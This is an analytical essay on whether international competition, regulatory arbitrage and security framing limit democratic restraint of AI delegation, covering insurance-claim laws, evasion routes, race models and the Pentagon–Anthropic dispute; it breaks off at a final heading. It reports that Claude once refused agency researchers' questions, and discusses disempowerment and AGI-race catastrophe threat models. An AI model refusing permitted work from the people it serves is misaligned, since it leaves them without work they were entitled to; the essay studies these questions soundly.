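# International competition and regulatory arbitrage as limits on democratic restraint of AI

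## What the objection says and how restraint leaks

Delegation to AI means giving an AI system a decision or task that people used to handle. A bank delegates when it lets software approve its loans, and an army does so when it lets software choose targets. A democratic brake is any limit on delegation that people set through law, courts, elections, collective bargaining or organized public pressure. For example, a legislature can forbid delegation for some kinds of decision, a court can void a decision that no person made, a union can bargain for a clause against delegation, and voters can remove a government that pushes it too fast.

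Several American states have passed laws limiting how health insurers use AI. In Arizona, a licensed physician must review the individual case and use independent medical judgment before an insurer denies a claim, as Arcand (2025) reported in *A new law in this state bans automated insurance claim denials*. The law took effect on July 1, 2026, according to Enlyte, a claims-services company. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), Indiana stops insurers from relying on AI alone to downcode a claim, which means paying it at the rate for a cheaper service than the one billed. Georgia will bar coverage decisions that rest solely on AI from January 2027, according to Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026*. These laws mostly concern refusals and reductions, and approvals can mostly go through without a clinician. RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* lists a clinician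 with final authority over adverse decisions as the first feature the new statutes share.

Suppose a country goes further and requires a human to make every decision on an insurance claim, including approvals. Its statute might borrow from a Florida bill, HB 527. The version on the Florida Senate website lets an insurer use AI to recommend approving or denying a claim, and defines a "qualified human professional" as someone with the authority to adjust or deny a claim. A later version from the Florida House of Representatives requires the insurer to record who made each denial or reduction, when, and on what basis.

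The usual objection is that such a rule holds only as long as other countries have one too. Otherwise firms would move, the work would come in from abroad, people would find ways around the rule, or the government would drop it for fear of falling behind. Countries differ enough to make this a real concern. In the second International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that over half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. They add that only a few jurisdictions have begun to turn voluntary practices for managing AI risk into legal requirements.

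### Why competition rewards delegation

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, who would like human control to last, give one of the fullest statements of the objection in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They begin by observing that economies and states serve human interests for two reasons. People steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Economies and states also depend on people, since a state needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, and a firm needs workers and customers with wages. AI that does people's work reduces this dependence, and it also weakens their deliberate control, because a strike has little force when a machine can do the striker's job.

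Competition then gives firms a motive to cede control to AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues argue that firms that keep strict human oversight would probably fall behind those that do not, perhaps until they could not compete at all. An employer can copy an AI system for the price of computing power and run it without rest, while human labour comes with payroll taxes, minimum wages and safety rules that have few equivalents for machines. States face similar pressure. Those that rely on people for defence, economic development or regulation may lose ground to those that give AI more power. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, control can pass to AI without anyone wanting it to, because "those who resist these pressures will eventually be displaced by those who do not."

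A rule that requires human oversight gives up some economic value, and the more it gives up, the stronger the incentive to evade it. If only some countries adopt such a rule, Kulveit and colleagues warn, the most powerful economies may end up being those whose populations have the least influence. They therefore expect these rules to serve mostly as temporary measures, though perhaps important ones until a more lasting solution is found.

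This could happen with every rule intact. Suppose two economies are the same size, and one delegates 20% of its decisions while the other delegates 80%. Weighted by size, the pair delegates 50%. If the heavy delegator grows three percentage points faster each year, it will be about twice as large as the other after 24 years, and the weighted figure will be 60%, though neither country has changed its policy. With a growth gap of half a point, the same shift takes about 140 years. The speed of the shift therefore depends on the size of the gap, but Kulveit and colleagues argue from incentives, which give only its direction. They also cite Dafoe's 2015 view that economic and military competition constrains large-scale outcomes even where each actor is free to make uncompetitive choices for a time, though that could mean many electoral terms.

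The objection is strongest for the development of the most capable AI systems. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that even a state confident in its own domestic governance faces economic and military pressure to pursue more advanced systems, because it risks falling behind its rivals if it slows down alone. He concludes that almost any lasting restraint requires states to be able to verify one another's compliance. But he adds that the verification he has in mind is less useful to governments that accept much lower assurance, such as those relying on legal liability. A rule about insurance claims needs only this lower assurance, because the speed of claims handling doesn't affect a country's military security.

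The objection assumes that delegation makes the delegator better at something and that the delegator can use that advantage against those who abstain. If foreign insurers cannot sell policies in the example country, they cannot use their efficiency to take customers from its own insurers, so the pressure has to come some other way.

### Five routes around a brake

A jurisdiction defects when it permits what others restrain and so gains from their restraint. Firms and users can exploit the difference through regulatory arbitrage, which means arranging an activity to fall under the laxer rules. Leakage is the part of the restrained activity that reappears elsewhere because of the restraint. Formal models express it as a rate.

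**Relocation.** A firm can move its offices, staff or computers. Our insurer might shift its claims department to a country with no such rule and go on serving the same customers from there. This works if the statute covers claims processed on national territory, but not if it covers claims by residents. The European Union chose wide coverage for its AI Act. As Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) explain in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, the Act applies to systems that a provider places on the EU market or puts into service there, systems with an EU-based deployer, and systems whose outputs people use in the EU. They still expect firms to look for gaps, for instance by distancing their systems from the EU market. Wide coverage also has a drawback. In *AI regulation*, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025) describe governments and companies as having to trade the risk of arbitrage against the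 risk of fragmentation, in which the rules differ from one market to the next.

**Import** brings in finished work from abroad and, unlike relocation, doesn't require a domestic firm to move anything. A resident might buy insurance from a foreign company whose software settles claims in seconds, or a domestic insurer might buy completed assessments from a foreign contractor and have an employee sign them. Both leave a contract and a payment that a regulator can inspect.

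**Remote access** lets an individual user reach a foreign system over the internet. An insurance adjuster, for example, can paste claim files into a chatbot that runs abroad and copy its answers into the forms, possibly without the insurer knowing. Hardware controls help little against this because using a model takes much less equipment than training one. According to Barnett, training a frontier model takes 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, the specialized chips that AI runs on, while a single cluster of a few GPUs can run the trained model.

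**Override** occurs when a higher authority displaces the brake. In a federation, federal law can displace state law, which is called preemption; elsewhere a government may invoke national security to suspend the ordinary rules. The example country's parliament might exempt insurers from the human-decision rule because a rival's financial sector was pulling ahead. The United States came fairly close to a much larger override in 2025, when Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Abiri (2025) records in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that proponents warned of losing an AI arms race to China without the moratorium. The House passed the measure, but it did not become law.

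**Threat.** Insurers tell the finance committee that they will leave, and the committee shelves the bill, though nobody has moved, imported or overridden anything. This is regulatory chill, the failure to raise standards for fear of losing business or power to rivals. Abiri cites a May 2023 Reuters report in which OpenAI's chief executive raised the possibility of leaving the EU if its regulations were too burdensome. Such a warning is easy for a company to make, and it can work even if the company would never carry it out. This route is also the hardest to study, because a rule that never passed produces no compliance data.

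Plenty of evasion uses none of these routes. Yew and colleagues describe firms adding "human veneers", people placed on top of an automated system so that it arguably falls outside the legal definition of AI. They present their examples largely as hypotheses, supported by analogies from other fields, because the AI Act is too new to have produced much of a record. An adjuster who signs 400 machine-written decisions an hour, nine seconds each, would be such a veneer. This rubber-stamping shows that someone drafted or enforced the rule badly, but it is poor evidence that foreign competition defeated the rule, because it could happen even if there were only one country.

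### Evasion, cost and futility

Statements of the objection tend to combine several claims. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), for example, argues that safety rules in one country put it at a competitive disadvantage, that development migrates to less cautious jurisdictions, and that the existential risk moves without shrinking. This implies that firms evade the rule, that the country is harmed economically, and that the world is no better off. Each claim could be true without the others, and the first two are harder to reconcile than they seem, because a rule that everyone evades at little cost cannot also be ruinous. The exception is relocation, where the country may lose the jobs and still be subject to the machine decisions.

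In the insurance example, evasion would mean that software still decides residents' claims, regardless of what is written on the forms. Evidence for or against it would come from conduct, such as where insurers process their claims, how many residents hold foreign policies, how long adjusters spend on each file, and how often they depart from the software's recommendation. Records like those in the Florida bill would provide some of this evidence, but national income statistics would not.

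Under the cost claim, people obey the rule. Adjusters decide every insurance claim, and as a result premiums rise, payouts slow down or capital goes elsewhere. Testing this means comparing prices, productivity and investment with those of a similar country that has no such rule. Figures for individual firms are easier to find. For the AI Act, Yew and colleagues report estimates of up to €400,000 to bring some systems into compliance, and up to 17% on top of development costs. These are the upper ends of forecasts, and a firm's compliance bill is not the same as a country's loss, because part of the bill pays for something voters wanted. Even a proven cost would not show that restraint had failed, since democracies choose to pay for some expensive things. The dispute would be over whether the rule is worth its cost and whether voters will keep paying it.

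Futility differs from the others because people obey the rule and the country can afford it, but total delegation is the same as it would have been without the rule, because a rival's advance has made up the difference. For this to happen, the restrained activity has to reappear abroad in full, or the restrained country has to shrink in weight as in the calculation above. Foreign insurers automating all their claims would not be enough to show futility. If they would have done so anyway, the rule still leaves the world with one country's worth more human decisions. A government that aimed to give its own residents a human decision has also succeeded, whatever happens elsewhere. Futility matters more to those who, like Kulveit and colleagues, care about human influence over the economy as a whole.

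The claim that restraint is futile is much more plausible for frontier systems that could cause a catastrophe than for AI that handles insurance claims. The danger from frontier systems depends mostly on whoever has gone furthest, so ten countries that abstain gain little safety if an eleventh does not. Barnett notes that once a developer has trained such a model, other states may have no way to verify that every copy is gone. In insurance, the effects add up across many separate decisions, so each country's restraint makes some difference.

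Evidence that restraint is futile has to address what the rival would have done if the other state had not held back. *Technological change and the international system* comes close. It examines states' adoption of technology over the past two hundred years and finds that they adopted faster when power was less concentrated internationally, and so when competition between states was stronger. This supports the premise that rivalry speeds adoption, but does not establish whether one state's abstention changes another's pace. Adopting a technology is also broader than using it to replace human judgment.

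The speed at which AI spreads weakens the cost claim but strengthens the futility claim, so the two should be kept apart. Abiri argues against removing safety rules to win a race. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months, so a lead gained through deregulation would soon be gone. If he is right, a country that pauses also loses less than its critics fear, since it can catch up quickly. But fast diffusion also means that one country's caution does little to stop others from getting the technology.

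Some of the available evidence bears on these claims more directly than the rest. Formal models show what follows from assumed payoffs, but not whether those payoffs are right. Experiments and surveys measure how people react to a rival when the stakes are far lower than those a government faces. Statistics and institutional histories cover decades of taxes, labour standards and trade, but apply to AI only by analogy. The most direct evidence is how firms and legislatures have behaved under actual AI rules, but it covers only a few years, so it can hardly settle what happens to restraint over a generation.

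## Formal models of restraint between rivals

Suppose a country requires a human to decide every insurance claim. The rule prevents 100 automated decisions at home but causes 30 more in other countries. The leakage rate is the increase abroad divided by the decrease at home, so here it is 30%, and the rule reduces automated decisions worldwide by 70.

At a leakage rate of 100%, the rule moves automated decisions abroad without reducing their total number. Above 100%, it adds more abroad than it removes at home. Restraint by one country is therefore self-defeating only at 100% or more. At 90%, the total still falls by ten for every hundred automated decisions removed at home. But this assumes that all decisions matter equally. If the foreign software makes errors twice as often as the domestic software, a rate of 50% leaves the total number of software errors unchanged.

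A government that expects little leakage may still refuse to restrain AI because it fears falling behind a rival. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, shows when that fear is reasonable.

### Three games between two countries

In this model, two countries each choose whether to restrain or permit delegation. The table shows one country's payoffs on an arbitrary scale, and its rival faces the same ones.

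| | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game | Restraint always best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It permits, the rival restrains | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| It restrains, the rival permits | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both permit | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a country scores higher by permitting, whatever its rival does. It gets 5 rather than 3 if the rival restrains, and 1 rather than 0 if the rival permits. Both countries therefore permit and get 1 each, though both would have preferred the 3 they would get if both restrained. People who call unilateral restraint hopeless usually have this game in mind.

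In the assurance game, also known as the stag hunt, each country does best by matching its rival. Joint restraint and joint permission are both stable, so a government willing to restrain AI still needs confidence that the other side will too. If restraint is a country's best choice whatever its rival does, it has no reason to wait. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a test of how AI models choose in such games, treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. The same two countries could therefore be in different games over different uses of AI.

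Even a prisoner's dilemma can support restraint if the countries play it repeatedly. Suppose they choose once a year, and each restrains until the other permits, then permits for good. A country that breaks the arrangement gets 5 instead of 3 this year, a gain of 2. From next year on it gets 1 instead of 3, a loss of 2 every year. Let d be the weight it gives to a payoff one year away, compared with the same payoff today. A payoff two years away has weight d², and so on, so the future losses add up to 2d/(1 − d). Restraint holds if this is at least 2, so d must be at least 0.5.

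That threshold is fairly low, but it rises if cheating goes unnoticed. If the rival takes five years to respond, the cheater collects 5 a year for five years, and the condition becomes d⁵ ≥ 0.5, or a yearly weight of about 0.87. Treaty inspections help partly by shortening this delay. The weight must also reflect the chance of another round. A country that expects to win outright need not worry about later punishment, so repetition protects a rule on insurance claims better than a pause on superintelligence. Repetition also doesn't guarantee restraint, since two countries that each expect the other to permit will both keep permitting.

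### Racing for a prize

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) replaced the yes-or-no choice with a continuous one. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 in a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is the level of enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

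Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team reduces its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing is worth s × e, so the expected gain is seε/μ. The team's AI also becomes riskier by ε, but this matters only if the team wins, which has probability 1/n among n teams, so the expected loss is ε/n. The gain and loss are equal at s = μ/(en). If that figure is above 1, teams choose complete safety. With more teams, each is less likely to win and so has less to lose from a dangerous AI, and the safety level falls.

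Information makes the race more dangerous. When each team knows its own capability, the weak ones cut more precautions to make up for it. When everyone knows everyone's capability, what counts is the gap between the top two, because a leader with a rival close behind takes few precautions. With μ = 2 and e = 1, the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these risks of disaster:

| Number of teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
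|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Halving the enmity between five uninformed teams cuts their risk from 60% to 20%. Adding teams can also reduce risk in one case, when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. The winner of a larger field is then more likely to be a strong team that can be careful and still win.

In this model, only the winner's precautions affect safety, so a country that loses the lead by regulating itself makes nobody safer. But that conclusion follows directly from the assumption that the first AI determines the entire outcome.

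Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) asked in *To regulate or not* when it makes sense to regulate such a race. In their model, an unsafe developer avoids the cost of precautions and moves s times as fast as a safe one. It also runs a risk p of a setback that wipes out its winnings, and it loses that round's income if a monitor catches it. The 100 simulated developers copy whoever is doing well rather than calculating the best strategy.

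If the final prize is close, income along the way is small by comparison and can be ignored. Two safe developers share a prize B after W rounds, so each gets B/(2W) per round. Two unsafe developers finish s times as fast but lose their winnings with probability p, so each expects (1 − p)sB/(2W) per round. The group therefore does better if both are safe when p is above 1 − 1/s, which is about 33% for s = 1.5.

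An unsafe developer racing a safe one takes the whole prize, worth (1 − p)sB/W per round. Safe conduct spreads by imitation only if it does better than unsafe conduct against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals, which requires p to be above 1 − 1/(3s), or about 78% when s = 1.5.

Regulation helps when the risk is between 33% and 78%, because the group would be better off if everyone acted safely but its members drift towards unsafe conduct. Above 78%, developers act safely without regulation, and below 33%, a safety rule makes them slower and poorer. If the prize is far away, steady income matters more and most developers act safely without regulation. In that case, over a range of fairly low risks, developers are more cautious than is best for the group, and closer monitoring reduces their total payoff.

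Han and colleagues present this as a warning against blanket regulation, but they measure social welfare as the developers' average payoff. An extension lets setbacks spread among the racers, though not to people outside the race. Protecting those people is the main reason for democratic restraint, so the finding that regulation can do harm is mostly about developers' returns. How people respond to the risk itself is also somewhat uncertain. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a version of the race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, and the players' choices depended more on the rival's last move and on who was ahead than on the risk.

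### Races between states

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two identical countries developing AGI, meaning AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. Each chooses a normal pace or a faster one that gives less attention to risk. If being first is worth more than the perceived danger of haste, both tend to hurry. If the danger is greater, they may still hurry, but cooperation becomes more stable. The model assumes that exactly one of the countries will certainly develop AGI, so it leaves out the option that many advocates of restraint want, which is that neither does. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds risks that accumulate over time, which could also make cooperation possible.

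*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race that allows a pause. Two states compete over superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human thinking in almost every economically relevant field. If a state races and wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. The model measures the harm from that catastrophe, C, against the value of winning safely, which it sets at 1.

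Their formulas can produce all three games from the earlier table. When two equally capable states compete for a winner-takes-all prize, with little uncertainty about what it takes to win, both race if C is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in an assurance game, and above 8.9 each pauses whatever the other does. If the loser still gets 30% of the prize, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. When one state has a lead, it is also possible that the leader pauses while the laggard races to overtake it.

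So the answer depends heavily on how governments weigh catastrophe against victory. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm from catastrophe is rising, and cite polls, open letters and the AI safety summits of 2023 and 2024. These show that people are worried, but not that their worry has come to outweigh their eagerness to win, which is the comparison the thresholds depend on. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

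A forum post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, gives a simpler version of the same calculation. If a country builds superintelligence while its rival holds back, it gets a victory worth W with probability 1 − p and a disaster costing D with probability p. If it also holds back, it gets zero, so holding back is at least as good when p ≥ W/(W + D). If disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good, a 10% risk is enough to turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) likewise calls the race a trust dilemma. They argue that the usual reason for racing, a decisive military advantage for the winner, also makes the race more likely to end in a great-power war.

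An assurance game still leaves a cautious government exposed if its rival doesn't stop. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause by the leading country alone. The follower starts six months behind and advances through its own research and by copying the leader's methods, which initially supply 81% of its progress. After the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy, so it takes 12 months to catch up. The chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race, 29% if the leader alone pauses for 12 months while continuing safety research, and 27% if both pause in this way.

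The leader can therefore get almost all of the benefit of that joint pause by pausing alone. Its pause slows the follower too, which amounts to negative leakage. However, the follower overtakes after 12 months, while a joint pause can last 24 months and cut the risk to 7%.

Other kinds of domestic restraint backfire in the same model. Capping the leader's monthly risk lowers the risk from its own systems from 75% to 65% but raises the global risk from 80% to 97%. The cap slows the leader late in the race, when the technology is most dangerous, and gives an unrestrained follower time to catch up. By contrast, limiting research to 5% of the leader's computing power throughout the race, with 25% for safety, lowers the global risk to 41%. The leakage rate doesn't reflect these effects because it measures only how much activity moves abroad, not how long the world spends in danger.

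Gan calls these numbers illustrative, and several come from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They also depend on the assumption that the danger ends everywhere once one country reaches the finish. If the follower's systems stay dangerous until it finishes too, the 24-month joint pause leaves the risk at 79%, about where it started.

### Competition without a finish line

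Most regulatory competition has no final prize, because jurisdictions compete for residents, firms and investment year after year. In 1956 the economist Charles Tiebout argued that such competition could improve public policy. If households can move freely among many towns, know what each one offers, and bear the full effects of their choice, they will sort themselves into the towns that suit them. A town that charges too much for what it provides loses residents. On this view, one country can have people decide insurance claims and pay higher premiums as a result, while its neighbour prefers cheaper software, and neither has a reason to copy the other.

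In 1974 the law professor William Cary made the opposite argument about American company law. A firm can incorporate in Delaware without moving its offices or staff there, and Delaware law then governs relations between its managers and shareholders. Cary argued that states competing for incorporation fees had weakened shareholder protection, because managers choose the state. Critics replied that investors pay less for shares in badly governed companies, so managers have a reason to choose states with laws that protect shareholders.

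The two cases differ in whether the people who pick the jurisdiction also live with the results. Residents who choose an insurance regime for themselves fit Tiebout's model. If insurers choose the regime and policyholders bear the mistakes, the case is closer to Cary's account of Delaware, unless customers can recognize bad claims handling and switch. Most customers learn how their insurer handles claims only after something has gone wrong.

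In *Global Value Chains and Labor Standards*, Im and McLaren (2023) find that globalization can push standards both up and down. In their model, employers divide production into tasks and send each task to the country where it costs least. Better working conditions raise costs, and each government sets minimum standards to maximize its own citizens' welfare. Trade raises incomes, and richer workers want better conditions, so every country ends up with stricter standards than it would have without trade.

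Adding one more country to the trading system has a different effect. An existing member's standards fall if the newcomer's workers have very similar skills to its own, because employers can easily switch between the two, and rise if the skills are very different. Im and McLaren cite South Korea's sharp minimum wage increases in 2017 and 2018, after which Korean firms with foreign affiliates moved some production abroad, but only to subsidiaries elsewhere in East Asia. For the insurance rule, the similar rival might be a country that shares the language and has trained adjusters.

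In the model, governments set standards higher than is efficient because foreign consumers pay part of the cost through higher prices. This result assumes that unregulated employers already provide the efficient level of safety and comfort, which many supporters of labour law would dispute. The fall in standards when a similar country competes is easier to accept, since it requires only that employers can move tasks cheaply. But standards fall from a level that trade had already raised, so a country that loosens a rule under competition would not necessarily have had stricter rules with closed borders.

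### Where the payoffs come from

None of these models can settle the dispute between Abiri and those who would deregulate to win the race, because the modelers had to assume an answer when they chose the payoffs.

The race models also fit the building of frontier systems much better than everyday adoption. A frontier developer may hope for a lead that nobody can reverse. An insurer that automates its claims lowers its costs this year, but its competitors can buy similar software next year. Everyday adoption has no last round or final prize, so it is better described as a repeated game, in which restraint requires only that governments care moderately about the future.

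The models also simplify by treating a country as a single player. Roussel and colleagues concede that American politicians facing elections may act against their country's long-term interest. Democratic restraint arises from this kind of internal conflict. Permitting delegation might be worth 5 to a country's insurers but have negative value for its policyholders, and the game the country plays with other countries depends on which group its government listens to.

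The conclusion can also reverse if careless delegation harms the country that permits it. Insurers might pay fraudulent claims, lose lawsuits over wrongful refusals, or dismiss adjusters they later need. This harm can be added to the prisoner's dilemma above by subtracting h from the payoff of any country that permits delegation. If h is below 1, permitting is still the better choice whatever the rival does. If h is between 1 and 2, permitting is better only if the rival restrains. If h is above 2, restraint is better whatever the rival does. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) makes a related case by treating risk management as a core part of a competitive national AI strategy.

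Harm changes behaviour only if it reaches whoever makes the decision soon enough to affect it. An insurer may ignore mistakes that hurt its customers, but a government that needs those customers' votes may respond to them. Both might fail to notice the slow loss of human influence that worries Kulveit and colleagues until it was too late to reverse.

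## Securitization theory and AI as a national-security matter

A race model requires an assumption about how bad it would be to lose. In politics, someone has to persuade others how bad losing would be, and securitization theory describes how they do it. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). A speaker, usually someone with authority such as a minister or a general, claims that something threatens the survival of a thing worth protecting, such as a state, a people or a way of life. The speaker then asks for an exceptional measure, one that ordinary rules would forbid or delay, and an audience accepts or rejects the claim.

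Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde call an attempt to present something as an existential threat a securitizing move. To succeed, the claim must win enough support from its audience that the government could adopt an emergency measure, even if it never does. A finance minister who said that slow insurance claims threatened the nation's survival would be making a securitizing move, but it would almost certainly fail.

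Securitization theory is about persuasion, so a securitization can succeed whether or not the threat is real. The theory's founders generally preferred to keep issues in ordinary politics, where people have time to argue. Democratic restraint depends on that time, since courts have to hear cases and legislatures have to debate bills.

Other scholars thought this gave too much weight to speeches. In *Security and Immigration* (2002), Didier Bigo argued that police, border and intelligence officials had made migration a security issue largely through daily work with databases, patrols and risk profiles. Thierry Balzacq's *The Policy Tools of Securitization* (2008) made a related argument about the EU's data-exchange systems. If they are right, research on the securitization of AI needs to cover procurement contracts and legal exemptions as well as speeches.

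### Who calls AI a race, and who believes it

The White House opened its July 2025 AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race", by declaring that the United States was racing for global dominance in AI. Homeland Security Newswire's *The AI Race Isn't Real* collects this and similar statements. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, ordering the military to adopt AI in a range of systems, wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

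However, a country can survive and remain safe without dominating AI. Vice President JD Vance came closer to claiming that survival was at stake when he warned that a pause could leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI. Some of the starkest claims of this kind come from outside government. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes an essay opposing safety regulation in which the investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese global dominance the single greatest risk of AI.

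Abiri thinks China's leaders also treat AI as a contest for national survival, but the statements he quotes are milder than that. Xi Jinping called AI a strategic technology, told officials to master advanced chips, and warned of AI's risks. Transformer finds that China's main AI strategy is about spreading AI through the economy and does not mention artificial general intelligence (AGI). It also finds no state effort to pool computing power for building AGI, though several heads of Chinese AI companies say they are pursuing it. So there is good evidence that China wants to lead in AI, but much less evidence that its government is racing for the decisive advantage that many in Washington fear.

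Audiences have responded unevenly to security claims. In 2017, according to Transformer, OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. The Biden administration took the threat seriously enough to restrict chip exports, but it did not accept every policy justified on those grounds. According to the AI Now Institute, a technology lobby argued in 2021 that antitrust bills would endanger national security. Twelve former security officials made a similar argument in a letter, and Politico found that all of them had ties to organizations linked to or funded by large technology companies. President Biden had already rejected this reasoning in an executive order that July, declaring that the answer to foreign monopolies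 was more competition at home.

Congress similarly seems more willing to accept that falling behind China is a threat than to accept the measures proposed against it. Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Chuck Schumer have both warned about this, but the moratorium on state AI laws still failed.

Much of the deregulation that did happen needed no exceptional powers. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI with an order of his own, as any president may. The race with China served as an argument within ordinary politics, where opponents could answer it. *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (Harding, Turobov and colleagues, 2026) brought together diplomats, economists and security scholars to answer that argument.

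### Exemptions in European law

Europe's security exemptions fit Bigo's and Balzacq's accounts of securitization better than they fit a theory of dramatic speeches. The EU AI Act does not cover systems that anyone, whether an army or a private contractor, supplies or uses exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. Because the purpose must be exclusive, the Act does apply if a police force later uses a military system for ordinary law enforcement, and a product sold for both civilian and military purposes has to comply as well.

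The Council of Europe, a human-rights organization with more members than the EU, opened an AI convention for signature in 2024. The convention does not cover national defence. Governments also do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, but those activities must still respect democratic institutions and international law, including human-rights law.

Legislators and diplomats wrote these exemptions through ordinary procedures, without having to declare an emergency. Rivalry in AI does not explain them very well either, because the EU treaties already reserved national security to the member states. The exemptions still have a large effect on democratic restraint, since a legislature that wants a person to approve every military target cannot rely on the AI Act and has to pass its own law.

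Governments might also stretch the exemption by calling more of their activities national security. The EU's Court of Justice limited this somewhat in 2020, when it held in a case about telephone and internet records that a government cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security. The court has not yet shown how strictly it would apply that principle to AI.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

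The clearest American example of security powers overriding a limit on delegation began with Anthropic's contract terms. The company had supplied its AI model, Claude, to American defence and intelligence agencies since 2024, and its terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, records as undisputed that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not directly see how the military used Claude.

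In autumn 2025 the defence department, now calling itself the Department of War, demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing surveillance law was not designed for what AI makes possible. On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. He was threatening to treat the company as either a danger to national security or essential to it.

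Anthropic refused. President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with it. Hegseth then formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws.

No voter or legislator chose a supplier's contract terms, so those terms are not a democratic restraint. Hegseth told Anthropic that a vendor should not have a veto over the department, which is a reasonable position for an elected government. Under "all lawful uses" terms, Congress and the courts would set the limits. But those limits protect people only where the law has kept up with the technology, and Anthropic complained that surveillance law had not.

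The courts then had to decide how far the government could go in the name of national security. In August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a chance to respond beforehand. The only official rationale was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. The government had also dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude once the military deployed it. The court held that invoking national security was "not a blank check" to punish critics, but it left the department free to choose another supplier.

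A month later the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which was made under a different statute. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the statute in the California case concerned sabotage by an "adversary", while the one in the Washington case covers manipulation by "any person". The majority found that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not its public advocacy, had prompted the designation. It also held that the department's failure to follow a mandatory procedure before acting was a harmless error.

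According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was at stake. The government had shown that Claude once refused to answer questions from researchers at an agency, and that Anthropic had objected that a possible operation would breach its terms. The government feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during active operations, and the majority found that fear reasonable. The dissenting judge would have required malicious intent. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a critical account by a law firm, adds that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals.

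Judges were the decisive audience here, and they disagreed, so the securitization failed under one law and succeeded under another. The means were routine, since Congress passed the procurement law in 2018 and contracting officers apply it through clauses and certificates. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that a power associated with hostile suppliers could now be used against American companies whose restrictions conflict with military needs.

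Foreign competition mattered less than talk of an AI race would suggest. The D.C. Circuit cited an active military conflict when it refused to suspend the designation in April, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. Competition from the department's other suppliers weakened Anthropic's bargaining position, and a law binding all of them would have removed that pressure without any agreement with China.

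The outcome could still change. In October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

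### Does deregulation buy security?

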